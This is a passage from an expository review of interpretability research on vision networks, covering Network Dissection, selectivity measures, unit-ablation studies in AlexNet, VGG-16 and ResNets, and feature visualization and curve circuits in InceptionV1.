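Zhou and colleagues also dissected the Places205 AlexNet at different points during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations. At 256 images per iteration, that is 2.56 million images, or roughly one pass through the training dataset. The full baseline training of 300,000 iterations was about 31 passes.

Some units settle even earlier. Unit 138 already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, when the network had processed only a quarter of the training images. Other units change during training, such as units 74 and 108, which both detected roads at first and later detected cars and airplanes. Perhaps they first responded to the surfaces on which these vehicles often stand.

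The team found no evidence that conv5 units start as texture detectors and develop into object detectors, which would match the order in which textures and objects appear from lower to higher layers. Units 74 and 108 changed their concept without changing category, since road, car and airplane are all objects in Broden.

### Fine-tuning on other images

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. Both reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch on the new images, and did so faster.

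About half of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept when the training data changed, 139 when it changed from ImageNet to Places and 135 in the other direction. The number of different objects with a detector fell and then rose in the network that switched to Places, and declined slowly in the one that switched to ImageNet. This matches the difference between networks trained from scratch on the two datasets.

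In the network that switched to training on Places, unit 15 first detected white dogs, then had "white" and "crystalline" as its top labels, and finally detected waterfalls. Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures and corrals. In the network that switched in the opposite direction, several units became dog detectors, including unit 132, which had previously detected hair.

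The team sorted the 117 units that changed during the move to Places by what their old and new concepts had in common. For example, a white dog and a waterfall are very different things, but they can look alike in colour and texture.

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Only 13 of the 117 units switched to a similar type of object, while 96 still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour. Fine-tuning seems to keep the visual pattern a unit already responds to and use it to detect whatever is useful in the new images.

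The figure of about half is less exact than it seems. The 139 unchanged and 117 changed units add up to all 256, so the count probably includes units whose best match was below the detector threshold. Such a unit's top label can easily change even when its responses barely do. But a unit can also keep a broad label such as "dog" while switching from one kind of dog to another.

Still, the result is relevant to the Places365-ResNet that was first trained on ImageNet. If ResNet units keep their concepts as often as AlexNet units do, around half of that network's units could still have the ones they learned from ImageNet.

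Dorszewski and colleagues found a similar mix of persistence and change in newer networks. They fine-tuned the supervised transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP on two much narrower tasks: distinguishing 200 bird species and distinguishing 8 types of blood cells. The late layers had fewer different concepts after fine-tuning on either task. After training on blood cells, more units had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, living things and activities.

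After fine-tuning on birds, CLIP gained many late-layer units for plants and animals, while DINOv2 and the supervised transformer hardly changed. DINOv2 was also the most accurate of the three on birds, at 87%, compared with 80% for CLIP. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change a network's units less when its existing concepts already suit the new task.

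## Testing the detectors: error rates in AlexNet, unit removal in VGG-16

Labels from Mechanical Turk workers and Network Dissection do not show how often a unit responds to things other than what its label names, or whether the network depends on that unit. Gale and colleagues counted how often AlexNet's units responded to images of the wrong class. Other researchers removed units from trained networks to see what the networks could no longer recognise, and reached conflicting conclusions.

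### Measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues randomly chose 233 units from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7 of the ImageNet AlexNet. They recorded each unit's activation for the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images favours the units, because the network had enough information to recognise every remaining image.

They scored the units in several ways, including top-60 precision, which is the share of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. This measure is modeled on the one from the 2014 study of object detectors, except that the label must be one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A unit that responds to dogs in general could score low because its top images show many breeds.

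Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares averages over all images:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for images of class A, the class with the highest mean, and μ_¬A is its mean activation for all other images. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to both groups, and 1 means it responds only to class A.

Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does. A unit with a score of 1 ranks every image of its class above all other images. Some researchers call such a unit a "grandmother cell", after the idea of a nerve cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

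Informedness also takes account of images further down the ranking. For a given class and threshold,

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Gale and colleagues used the class and threshold that gave each unit its highest value. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that responds to all classes alike scores about 0.

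These measures gave very different results for the same units. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was a grandmother cell. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds to Monarch butterflies.

CCMAS can be high for a unit that doesn't single out any class. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 1 for each of ten classes and 0 for the other 990. For any of those ten classes, μ_¬A is about 9/999 and the CCMAS is 0.98. Similarly, fc7 units in AlexNet had an average CCMAS of 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One fc7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", with a precision of 0.14.

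The CCMAS can also understate a unit's selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed an example in which a unit responds strongly to everything but always slightly more to one class. A threshold could separate that class perfectly, yet the unit's CCMAS is only 0.06.

### A Monarch butterfly unit

Whether unit 1199 in fc6 counts as a Monarch butterfly detector depends on the measure. Of its 60 most strongly activating images, 59 are Monarchs, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92. The 2014 study required a precision of 0.75, so the unit is a detector by that standard.

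But the dataset contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 95% of them. Monarchs occur over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 of them don't activate it at all. The CCMAS is high partly because about 83% of all images have an activation of exactly zero. These zeros keep the average for other classes low, even though more than 120,000 images of other things activate the unit to some degree.

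A lower threshold finds more Monarchs but admits many more images of other things. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, which could mean, for example, that 90% of Monarchs and 8% of all other images are above the threshold. These percentages seem good, but there are 580 times as many other images as Monarchs:

| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other images above it | Share of Monarchs found | Share of images above it that are not Monarchs |
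|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 90% hits, 8% false positives (example) | 1,117 | 57,624 | 90% | 98% |

Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the best threshold are not Monarchs, but their other figures imply a maximum of 98.7%. Recall can't exceed 94.2% because 72 Monarchs have an activation of zero, and with an informedness of 0.82, at most about 12% of the other images can be false positives. The difference between 99% and 98.7% is too small to affect the argument.

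The term "false-alarm rate" is more confusing because the paper uses it in two ways. The methods section defines it as the share of images from other classes that are above the threshold, but in the results it is the share of images above the threshold that come from other classes. For the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, the first definition gives a rate of at most about 9%, but the reported figure is above 99%. The lowest reported rate for any unit is 96%, which mostly reflects how rare each class is rather than almost complete failure.

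The choice of threshold also contributes. Informedness gives equal weight to the share of Monarchs missed and the share of other images admitted, so missing one Monarch counts as much as admitting 580 other images. Maximizing it therefore gives a low threshold. A user who wanted a list of Monarchs would choose a higher threshold and accept more misses.

Some of the false positives may be reasonable mistakes, since ImageNet has five other butterfly classes. But these classes have at most 1,300 images each, so they could account for no more than 6,500 of the roughly 57,600 false positives in the example. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

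They also compared the scores with people's impressions of synthetic images. For each unit, a program generated 100 images that strongly activated it, and volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units. The instructions told volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the other units may still respond to features of those kinds. Even clear images did not always match the other measures. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for conv5 unit 183, and the photograph that activated it most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but its CCMAS class was "monitor".

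### Bus units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16

The Monarch unit is in a fully connected layer, where Network Dissection can't score units because they have no activation maps. To test detectors from Network Dissection directly, Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks and ran them on 100 ImageNet images per class. ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so 300 of the 100,000 images were of buses.

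| Network | Unit | IoU for "bus" in Broden | Buses among the top 100 images | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 191 | 0.15 | 45 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 53 | 0.82 |

The table has two VGG-16 units because they tie for the highest IoU. None of the four units reaches a precision of 0.75. By chance, the top 100 images would include 0.3 bus images on average, and the better VGG-16 unit's top 100 include about 175 times as many. Its mean activation is also ten times as high for buses as for other images. The unit is strongly selective for buses, but its response alone isn't enough to identify one.

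The unit in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet clearly fails as a bus detector, since none of its top 100 images are buses. A higher IoU doesn't guarantee a more selective unit. In the same network, unit 582 has a lower IoU for "bus" (0.08), but 58 of its top 100 images are buses.

### How fair the test is

The main defence of the detector claim is that Network Dissection compares regions of Broden images with outlines of objects, whereas Gale and colleagues tested whether a unit could sort whole ImageNet photographs into classes. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so if a bus stands behind a parking meter in a picture labelled "parking meter", a correct response to the bus counts as an error. Two of the networks had also been trained on scenes, in which a bus usually fills less of the picture than in an ImageNet photograph.

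This defence may explain why 47 of the top 100 images for the best VGG-16 unit were not labelled as buses, but it explains GoogLeNet's unit 494 less easily. Network Dissection's website shows four example pictures for each unit, and none of the four for unit 494 contains a bus. Gale and colleagues checked these examples for all 49 bus detectors in the three networks and found 20 detectors with no bus in any of their four pictures. Many of the labels are therefore misleading even for Broden, and the low IoU threshold is a likely reason.

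Gale and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement is about the word "detector". They suggest that a unit might be called a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs, a unit would have to find at least 621 of the 1,241 images while accepting fewer than one in 1,000 of the other images. If the test contained equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, a unit with 90% hits and 8% false positives would pass easily. Whether a unit meets this definition therefore depends partly on how common the object is in the probe dataset.

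A poor detector can also be useful to the network. Suppose three units each respond to 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other images, and their errors are independent. All three would respond together to 73% of Monarchs but only 0.05% of other images, and about 71% of the images that activated all three would be Monarchs. Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, but a later layer can still benefit greatly from combining units that each make many mistakes. Researchers have to remove a unit to find out whether the network relies on it.

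### Removing units from VGG-16

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, labelled the units of a VGG-16 trained on Places365 and then removed some of them. They used a revised version of Network Dissection that relies on a segmentation network, a program that marks the objects, parts and materials in any photograph, instead of the outlines drawn by people in Broden. This let them test VGG-16 on new images of the same kind as its training images.

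The revised labels also have a weakness, because the segmentation network makes many errors. Its average IoU with human outlines of objects is only 23.4%. The mask also contains the top 1% of a unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%, which doubles the highest possible score for large concepts.

In the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, with an IoU of at least 0.04. This layer had the most kinds of objects, while the number of parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25. Many of the possible part labels are halves of an object, such as its top or left side. The larger mask may explain why conv5_3 matched 8 colours when conv5 of the Places AlexNet had only one colour detector.

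Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. VGG-16 had no labels for airplanes during training, though it had classes such as "runway" and "hangar". The team tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". A threshold of 23.4 on the unit's strongest activation in each image separated these classes from all others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and chance is 50%.

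Bau and colleagues present this as confirmation that unit 150 detects airplanes, but Gale and colleagues would probably have called it a failure. A balanced accuracy of 85.6% equals an informedness of 0.71, below the Monarch unit's 0.82. If recall and specificity are both 85.6%, nearly 99% of the ImageNet images above the threshold are not airplanes. The two studies disagree more about which number best describes units than about how units behave. The airplane unit had a harder task, though, because AlexNet had learned from photographs labeled as Monarchs, the same ones Gale and colleagues used to test it.

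To measure what each conv5_3 unit contributes, Bau and colleagues set the units' outputs to zero one at a time, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on the training images fell when each was removed. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on separate validation images, so that they didn't choose and test the units on the same images.

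The four most important units for "ski resort" match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from other scenes and its ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Ski resorts (chance 50%) | All classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
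| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network can barely recognise one, but its accuracy over all classes falls by less than one percentage point. With only those 20 units left, it still separates ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before. The result holds for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class lowered that class's accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6% on average.

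Rare classes cause the same problem here as in AlexNet. Only one validation image in 365 is a ski resort, and a network that finds nearly all of them can reach a balanced accuracy of 77.7% while wrongly accepting more than 40% of all other scenes. The 20 units carry much of the information about ski resorts, but this result doesn't show that they could reliably pick out ski resorts in an ordinary collection of photographs.

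The team chose these units for their effect on the class and only then looked at their labels. The experiment shows that a few units matter a great deal to each class, but not that units with a clear label matter more than others. A comparison of all the units gives better evidence on that point. Units among the four most important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their concept, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret.

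In the same study, an experiment on a network trained to generate pictures of churches did select units by their labels. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings in place. This directly links the units' label to the effect of removing them, but a network that generates images may use its units differently from one that recognises scenes.

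Bau and colleagues also made tiny changes to images that caused VGG-16 to misclassify them. When such a change made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Over 1,000 altered images, the units whose activity changed most were those the removal experiment had ranked as important for the original or new class. This supports the removal results, because the same units vary with the network's output even when none are removed.

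### Why earlier removals seemed to show the opposite

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had removed units and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They measured selectivity with the formula that Gale and colleagues later called CCMAS. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's test loss rose across all classes together. Loss measures error, taking into account how confident the network was in the right answer.

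The study used three networks: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

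Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct labels as the team removed more units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images were more robust to removal than the five that did worst. The team concluded that selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to units selective for features such as wheels or snow.

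Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit removals on AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places. They measured the loss of accuracy for each class and overall. Unit 115 in conv5 of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom".

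When every class has the same number of test images, the overall loss is the average of the losses for each class. Youth hostels and bedrooms together add (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points to the overall loss, about half of the 0.2-point total. In a network with 365 classes, a unit could be essential for one class and still appear unimportant overall.

For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing one unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. The team also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, whereas removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

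Even removing a unit with no special role will lower accuracy in the worst-affected of hundreds of classes, because some classes have many images that the network only just classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions, as in the earlier rotation experiment, instead of single units. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, accuracy in the worst-affected class fell less than when they removed single units. Picking the worst of many classes therefore doesn't fully explain the damage from removing units.

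In the Places AlexNet, removing a more selective unit caused less overall damage but more damage to the worst-affected class. Selectivity predicted the damage to that class better, and Zhou and colleagues call this relationship particularly strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, calls it relatively weak, with a correlation of about −0.22. The negative sign means that more selective units cause larger losses. A correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the variation, and although some selective units are critical for a class, many are not.

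Labels also help predict which class will be most affected by removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets to predict that class from a unit's IoU scores for all of Broden's concepts. On the units of two other AlexNets, it was right 38.7% of the time, choosing among 365 classes. Using a unit's selectivity for each class instead gave 38.1%, so a unit's concepts predict its role about as well as its responses to the classes themselves.

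### How much the testbed explains

The difference between overall and per-class accuracy resolves much of the dispute for networks with hundreds of classes. It explains less of the result for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten. With ten classes, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is much easier to notice than a drop of 0.06 points.

Redundancy is a more likely explanation for those networks. The last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network have 512 units each, or about 50 per class, so if one unit for a class is removed, others can take its place. The negative correlation also came mostly from early layers, where units respond to simple patterns needed to recognize all classes. In later layers, where researchers usually look for object detectors, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

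Another difference is batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks and found to make units less class-selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the Places AlexNet, removing a unit did less damage to the worst-affected class. Important single units may therefore be unusually easy to find in the original AlexNet and VGG-16, which don't use it. But ResNet-18 does use it, and removing one of its units still affected individual classes more than removing a random direction did.

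A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and shows a single object, which is its class. A bedroom contains many objects that are not classes themselves, so a scene network can use units that detect beds and lamps as intermediate steps. Tests of class selectivity on CIFAR-10 may have little bearing on such units.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing units is the wrong test anyway. It shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place, and if several units carry the same information, removing one makes that information look unimportant. They changed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

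loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training penalises selective units when α is negative and rewards them when it is positive. The average covers all convolutional layers. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random weights.

| Network and training images | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced | up to more than 2% better |
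| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | reduced by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | reduced by a factor of about 20 | about 2% worse |
| All networks tested | increased | significantly worse |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. The team also trained a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They checked whether the penalty had moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it had mostly suppressed selectivity in the mixtures too.

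This is strong evidence that these networks don't need class-selective units to classify images well, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have. Training with the penalty produces a different network, which has learned another way to do the task. The VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues tested depended on about 20 units to recognise ski resorts, though one trained with a penalty might spread the same information over hundreds. Removing units is the more relevant experiment for explaining how an existing network behaves.

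The small testbeds also limit the result. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test a scene network, and a penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy with ten classes could reduce it with 365. Training a VGG-16 on Places365 with the same penalty, then dissecting it and removing units class by class, would combine the two approaches. If the network kept its accuracy but lost its detectors for snow and beds, those detectors would be only one of several ways to reach that accuracy. If the detectors remained, class selectivity would be a poor measure of what Network Dissection finds.

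### Later removal experiments

Later work has mostly confirmed that removing a single unit can badly reduce a network's accuracy on one class. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) describes removing units from the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and a ResNet trained on ImageNet. In one selected example, removing a unit for mashed avocado dips reduced accuracy for "guacamole" by 84%. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this drop probably corresponds to about 40 photographs.

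*Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) ranked the units in a network's last convolutional layer by how orderly their activation patterns were for an ImageNet class. Removing about the top 38 units reduced the network's accuracy for one class to zero. When removal started with the least effective units, accuracy rose from 54% to 100% by the time 96% of the units were gone, then fell to zero.

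The rise to 100% may come from the way accuracy was measured. If all the test images belong to one class, a damaged network that assigns every image to that class scores 100%. The balanced test in VGG-16 avoids this problem, because such a network would score only 50%. However, Bau and colleagues found that removing the least important units could improve accuracy for a single class, so part of the rise could be real.

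According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing class-selective units does the most damage early in training. If so, the selective units in a finished network could partly be left over from a stage when the network depended on them more, which would help explain why many of them can be removed without much damage.

Removing groups of units from newer kinds of networks gives similar results. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing selected groups of connected units from vision transformers reduced accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units reduced it by 0.81. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found 26 units in an audio network that were specific to both classical music and jazz, and removing them affected those two genres more than removing random units did. Recognition of country and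 pop improved, similar to the slight improvement in some scene classes when a unit was removed from AlexNet.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) retrained networks after removing units to test whether the networks could learn to do without them, which none of the removals above shows. The study grouped units by the size of their weights in LeNet (a small early convolutional network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, removing the units with the top 10% of weights reduced both ResNets to about 10% accuracy, which is chance, and they didn't recover in 20 passes through the training data. They recovered after losing any other group, and sometimes did better than before. Most of the permanent damage came from removing units in a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

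Large weights also predicted a unit's importance in the Places AlexNet, measured by both overall and per-class damage. But Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the size of a unit's weights and its class selectivity in their ImageNet ResNet-50, and a negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network. So the units that a ResNet can't replace are probably not its most class-selective ones.

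## InceptionV1: synthesised images and connections between units

The studies described so far began with images and recorded which units they activated. Feature visualization instead starts with a unit and computes an image that activates it strongly. Researchers developed this technique mainly on the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1. Some of them then used the same network to study how the weights between units produce the units' responses.

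### From DeepDream to circuits

In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published *Inceptionism*, a blog post named after the Inception architecture. Their program, DeepDream, alters an image to increase the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so units that are already active have the most influence on the changes. Given a photograph of clouds, the program exaggerates any faint resemblance to a dog until a dog appears.

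In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published synthesised images for every channel of InceptionV1. The article appeared in Distill, an online journal with interactive figures. Google Research's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), described the network as "a strong vision model", though ResNets were already more accurate. A few months later, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released Lucid, a software library for making such images, with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid came with notebooks that anyone could run without installing anything.

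Olah then led a project at OpenAI on circuits, which are groups of units (or combinations of units) and the weights that connect them. The team published its results in Distill in 2020 and 2021. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that the work focused mostly on one model. He proposes fully understanding a single network as a challenge for the field and adds that "InceptionV1 seems like the obvious target given our investment".

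A researcher can interpret a weight between two units only if they know what both units respond to, so each unit the team had already studied made its neighbours easier to study. This knowledge applies only to one set of weights, because unit 379 in a newly trained copy of the network would respond to something else. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, few enough for a team to consider examining all of them.

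Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had chosen the settings for feature visualization mostly to suit the original GoogLeNet. If another network gives less clear images, its units may be harder to interpret, or the settings may not suit it.

### Computing an image for a unit

Whereas training adjusts a network's weights, feature visualization keeps them fixed and changes the image. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for image x. The program starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and moves all pixels a little in the direction that increases it:

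x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. For a convolutional unit, a(x) can be one value in the activation map or the sum of the whole map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used the sum.

Synthesised images have an advantage over photographs because everything in them is there to increase the unit's activation. A photograph also contains things that have no effect on the unit. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve units show clocks, but the unit responds to the curved rim.

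The simple procedure produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. These patterns resemble adversarial examples, the tiny changes that can make a network misclassify a photograph. The cause is not fully clear, but pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time seem to contribute, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers have used three kinds of regularisation, which means adding constraints that favour more natural images. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, but this also weakens real edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses another network, trained on photographs, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most convincing pictures, but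 it may be unclear which parts come from that network and which from the one under study.

Another solution is to describe the image differently. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths z of waves of different frequencies, which add up to the image x = Mz. A plain gradient step on z changes the image by

Δx = η M Mᵀ ∇a(x)

The matrix M scales the waves to match natural images, in which fine patterns are weaker than coarse ones. If M scales one wave by a tenth as much as another, the same gradient changes that wave's contribution to the image only a hundredth as much. The program therefore builds up broad shapes before fine noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. The new description allows the same images as before, so the best possible image is unchanged, but the program takes different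 steps and may end at a different image.

For most of their pictures, they combined this method with random transformations: a shift of up to 16 pixels, scaling of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. Each picture took 2,560 steps. They could not tell whether describing the image by waves only sped up the process or also acted as regularisation.

A single synthesised image can still mislead. The image for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The team generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit seems to respond mainly to fur texture, and one photograph that activates it shows a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

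### Ten curve detectors

The layer mixed3b is the output of InceptionV1's second Inception module and has 480 units. Ten of them respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves.

| Evidence | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | Maximised each unit's activation | Curves, reliably |
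| Photographs | Compared ImageNet images at different levels of activation | Clear curves at high levels, flatter or wrongly oriented ones at moderate levels |
| Drawn images | Varied the orientation, curvature and background of artificial curves | Strong responses only near the expected orientation |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that activate a unit | As one unit's response fades, the next unit's rises |
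| Incoming weights | Examined how earlier units produce the response | A recognisable method for detecting curves, plus many small weights without an explanation |
| Outgoing weights | Examined which later units use the response | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handwritten weights | Rebuilt the detectors without copying the trained weights | Similar responses |

Together, these tests give stronger evidence than any one alone. A synthesised image shows what can activate a unit but not how often this happens in photographs. Photographs show how the unit behaves in practice but can mislead researchers about what causes the activation. Researchers can check both against the weights, because a second, unrelated cause of strong activation would need its own connections.

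*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one of the ten units, 3b:379, in the most detail. The unit is active in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The groups matched the activations well, with clear curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom.

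However, strong activations are so rare that most of the patches labelled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. This is similar to what Gale and colleagues found for AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish a precision-recall curve because they thought labelling errors among the weak activations would dominate it. Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its size:

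contribution of activation a = a × P(a)

P(a) is how often the activation occurs, and the contributions of all levels add up to the unit's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total, and images labelled as unrelated or opposing account for the other 45%. Weighting by activation is reasonable because later layers multiply each activation by a weight, so an activation of 500 has a hundred times the effect of an activation of 5.

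Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that falsely activate the unit. Using a second kind of synthesised image, which shows the earlier units that contributed to the response, they found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as unrelated. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the earlier units with large weights are curve detectors, so a picture made from their contributions is likely to contain curves whatever was in the photograph. Having other people label the same patches would be a better check.

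Drawn curves test the unit more directly, because the experimenter controls their shape. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The unit responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness have little effect on it. It responds weakly to an angle when one side of the angle lines up with the preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner becomes rounder. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even this well-understood unit is not a robust detector.

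### How the weights detect a curve

The layer before mixed3b, mixed3a, has simpler curve detectors and line detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of these earlier units to each curve detector in mixed3b. Before ReLU, the value of a curve detector at position (x, y) is

p(x, y) = b + Σ w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

where the sum runs over the earlier units c and the 25 grid positions (i, j), a_c is the activation of unit c, and b is a constant. If an earlier unit detects curves of the same orientation, its positive weights form an arc across the grid. A long curve in the image activates the earlier unit at several points along this arc, and the contributions add up. An isolated short curve activates it at only one or two points, so the total is smaller.

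The weights along the arc are negative for earlier units with the opposing orientation, which explains why 3b:379 has its lowest values for curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The other detectors have the same pattern of weights, rotated, so understanding one makes the rest much easier to understand.

To make the grids, Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the 5 × 5 filters by those of the 1 × 1 layer before them. This is a simplification because it ignores the ReLU between the two.

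Rebuilding the detectors by hand tests whether this simplified account is sufficient. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compare the artificial units with the originals on drawn curves and find similar responses over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units handle colour and texture less well, so the handwritten weights capture how the network detects curves but not everything that makes the original detectors work on photographs.

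The negative weights also show that feature visualization is incomplete, because an image that maximises a unit's activation leaves out whatever suppresses the unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, propose computing a second image that minimises the value before ReLU. If a unit responds to one breed of dog partly because the snout of another breed is absent, only the second image would contain the other breed's snout. Hesse and colleagues describe the earlier circuit results on suppression as "anecdotal and limited to small-scale circuits". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also minimised activations in 2017, but mainly to explore the range of a unit's responses.

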